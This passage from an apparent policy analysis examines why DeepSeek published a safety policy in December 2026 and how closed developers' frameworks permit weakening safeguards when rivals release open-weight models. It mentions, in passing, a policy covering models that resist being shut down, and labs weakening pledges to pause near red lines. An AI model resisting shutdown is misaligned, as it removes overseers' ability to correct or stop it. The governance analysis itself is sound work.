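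**Outside tests** can't explain much of the policy's text. Cheng reports that Concordia AI published its assessment of V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. Eight days is very little time to write 12 pages, set up an ethics committee and get company approval. DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment, so the assessment and the policy look more like parts of one plan than cause and effect.

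Earlier criticism may have helped start that plan. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and model cards and to consider signing the EU code. A year later DeepSeek published a framework, promised model cards and borrowed from the code. But it hadn't answered the institute's survey for either edition, and dozens of other people were saying similar things.

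**China's draft export controls** fit the timing better, since they came out seven weeks before DeepSeek's policy, and the company registered for open releases within days. A company that may need official permission for every major release has good reason to show that it checks its models first. The policy also requires a separate approval for publishing weights, which is the point at which the controls would apply. The controls might explain why DeepSeek published a policy, but not most of what it contains. Nothing reported about the draft would lead DeepSeek to cover manipulation or a model that resists being shut down.

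**Findings about hacking** may also have contributed, since the timing fits. Z.ai and Moonshot had both acted on their models' abilities, but DeepSeek hasn't reported a similar discovery about its own models. It may have made one privately, and one would expect such a discovery to lead to a policy that stops the strongest models from being released automatically.

Closed developers were slowing down in the same weeks. OpenAI disclosed its training pause on 18 November, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting the speed at which AI improves itself, according to Liu. Cheng reports that both companies announced on 1 December that they were slowing down. DeepSeek published two days later. These announcements came too late to shape DeepSeek's text, but they could have affected when it was published.

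The order of events can't separate these causes, because nearly all of them fall between August and December 2026 and most would have pushed DeepSeek in the same direction. Knowing when DeepSeek set up its ethics committee would help. If the committee existed before August, neither the export controls nor EU enforcement can have started the process, although DeepSeek had known for a year that enforcement was coming. Earlier drafts of the policy, or letters between DeepSeek and the AI Office, would help more.

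On current evidence, the EU code very probably shaped the wording, either directly or through the Chinese framework. It is still unclear why DeepSeek published when it did, but the most likely reasons seem to be the export controls and the coming arrival of a stronger model.

### When rivals release without safeguards

Open developers also influence closed ones. Safety classifiers are the strongest example, since OpenAI released an open-weight one two years after Meta did.

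Closed developers could also respond to open models in a less welcome way, by weakening their own safeguards because an open model offers the same dangerous help without any. All three leading closed developers had provided for something like this in their frameworks by 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another company releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar provision, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger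 and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer: its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

None of these provisions is specific to open models, but they work differently when the rival's model is downloadable. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a real constraint if the rival runs a filtered service. If the rival has published its weights, users can remove every safeguard, so almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective. The only substantial limit is then OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

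The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some made their new conditions depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its policy. The institute did not report any company citing open models as the reason.

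There is also no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has used such a provision to remove a safeguard because of an open release. OpenAI's rule requires it to acknowledge such a step publicly, so outsiders should hear of it. In the closest case, gpt-oss, OpenAI used the comparison with other open models to justify an open release, not to remove a safeguard.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently done somewhat better than they pledged. According to the institute, they had said they would support a pause only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms others could verify. Yet by the end of November both had delayed training a model. No Chinese company is known to have agreed to stop with them.

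The EU code has the clearest rule under which open models reduce a closed developer's duties. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft unless anyone can download a more capable model. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still assess the model's risks. But open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the duty to protect a closed model's weights could end within a year of its release.

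DeepSeek's L1 uses nearly the same test as the EU, whether a model is weaker than the best open one, but for a different purpose. The EU drops the duty to guard such a model, while DeepSeek allows its release after an ordinary assessment, which is a much bigger step.

DeepSeek's and OpenAI's policies could also loosen each other. Suppose an American company launches a closed model that is much better at hacking than any before it. DeepSeek's unreleased model, which had matched the old frontier, drops from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek can publish it without showing a safety margin. OpenAI then confirms that a highly capable model is available without effective safeguards, and may relax its own. Both companies could do this while following their policies exactly, and only DeepSeek's red lines and OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk could still stop them.
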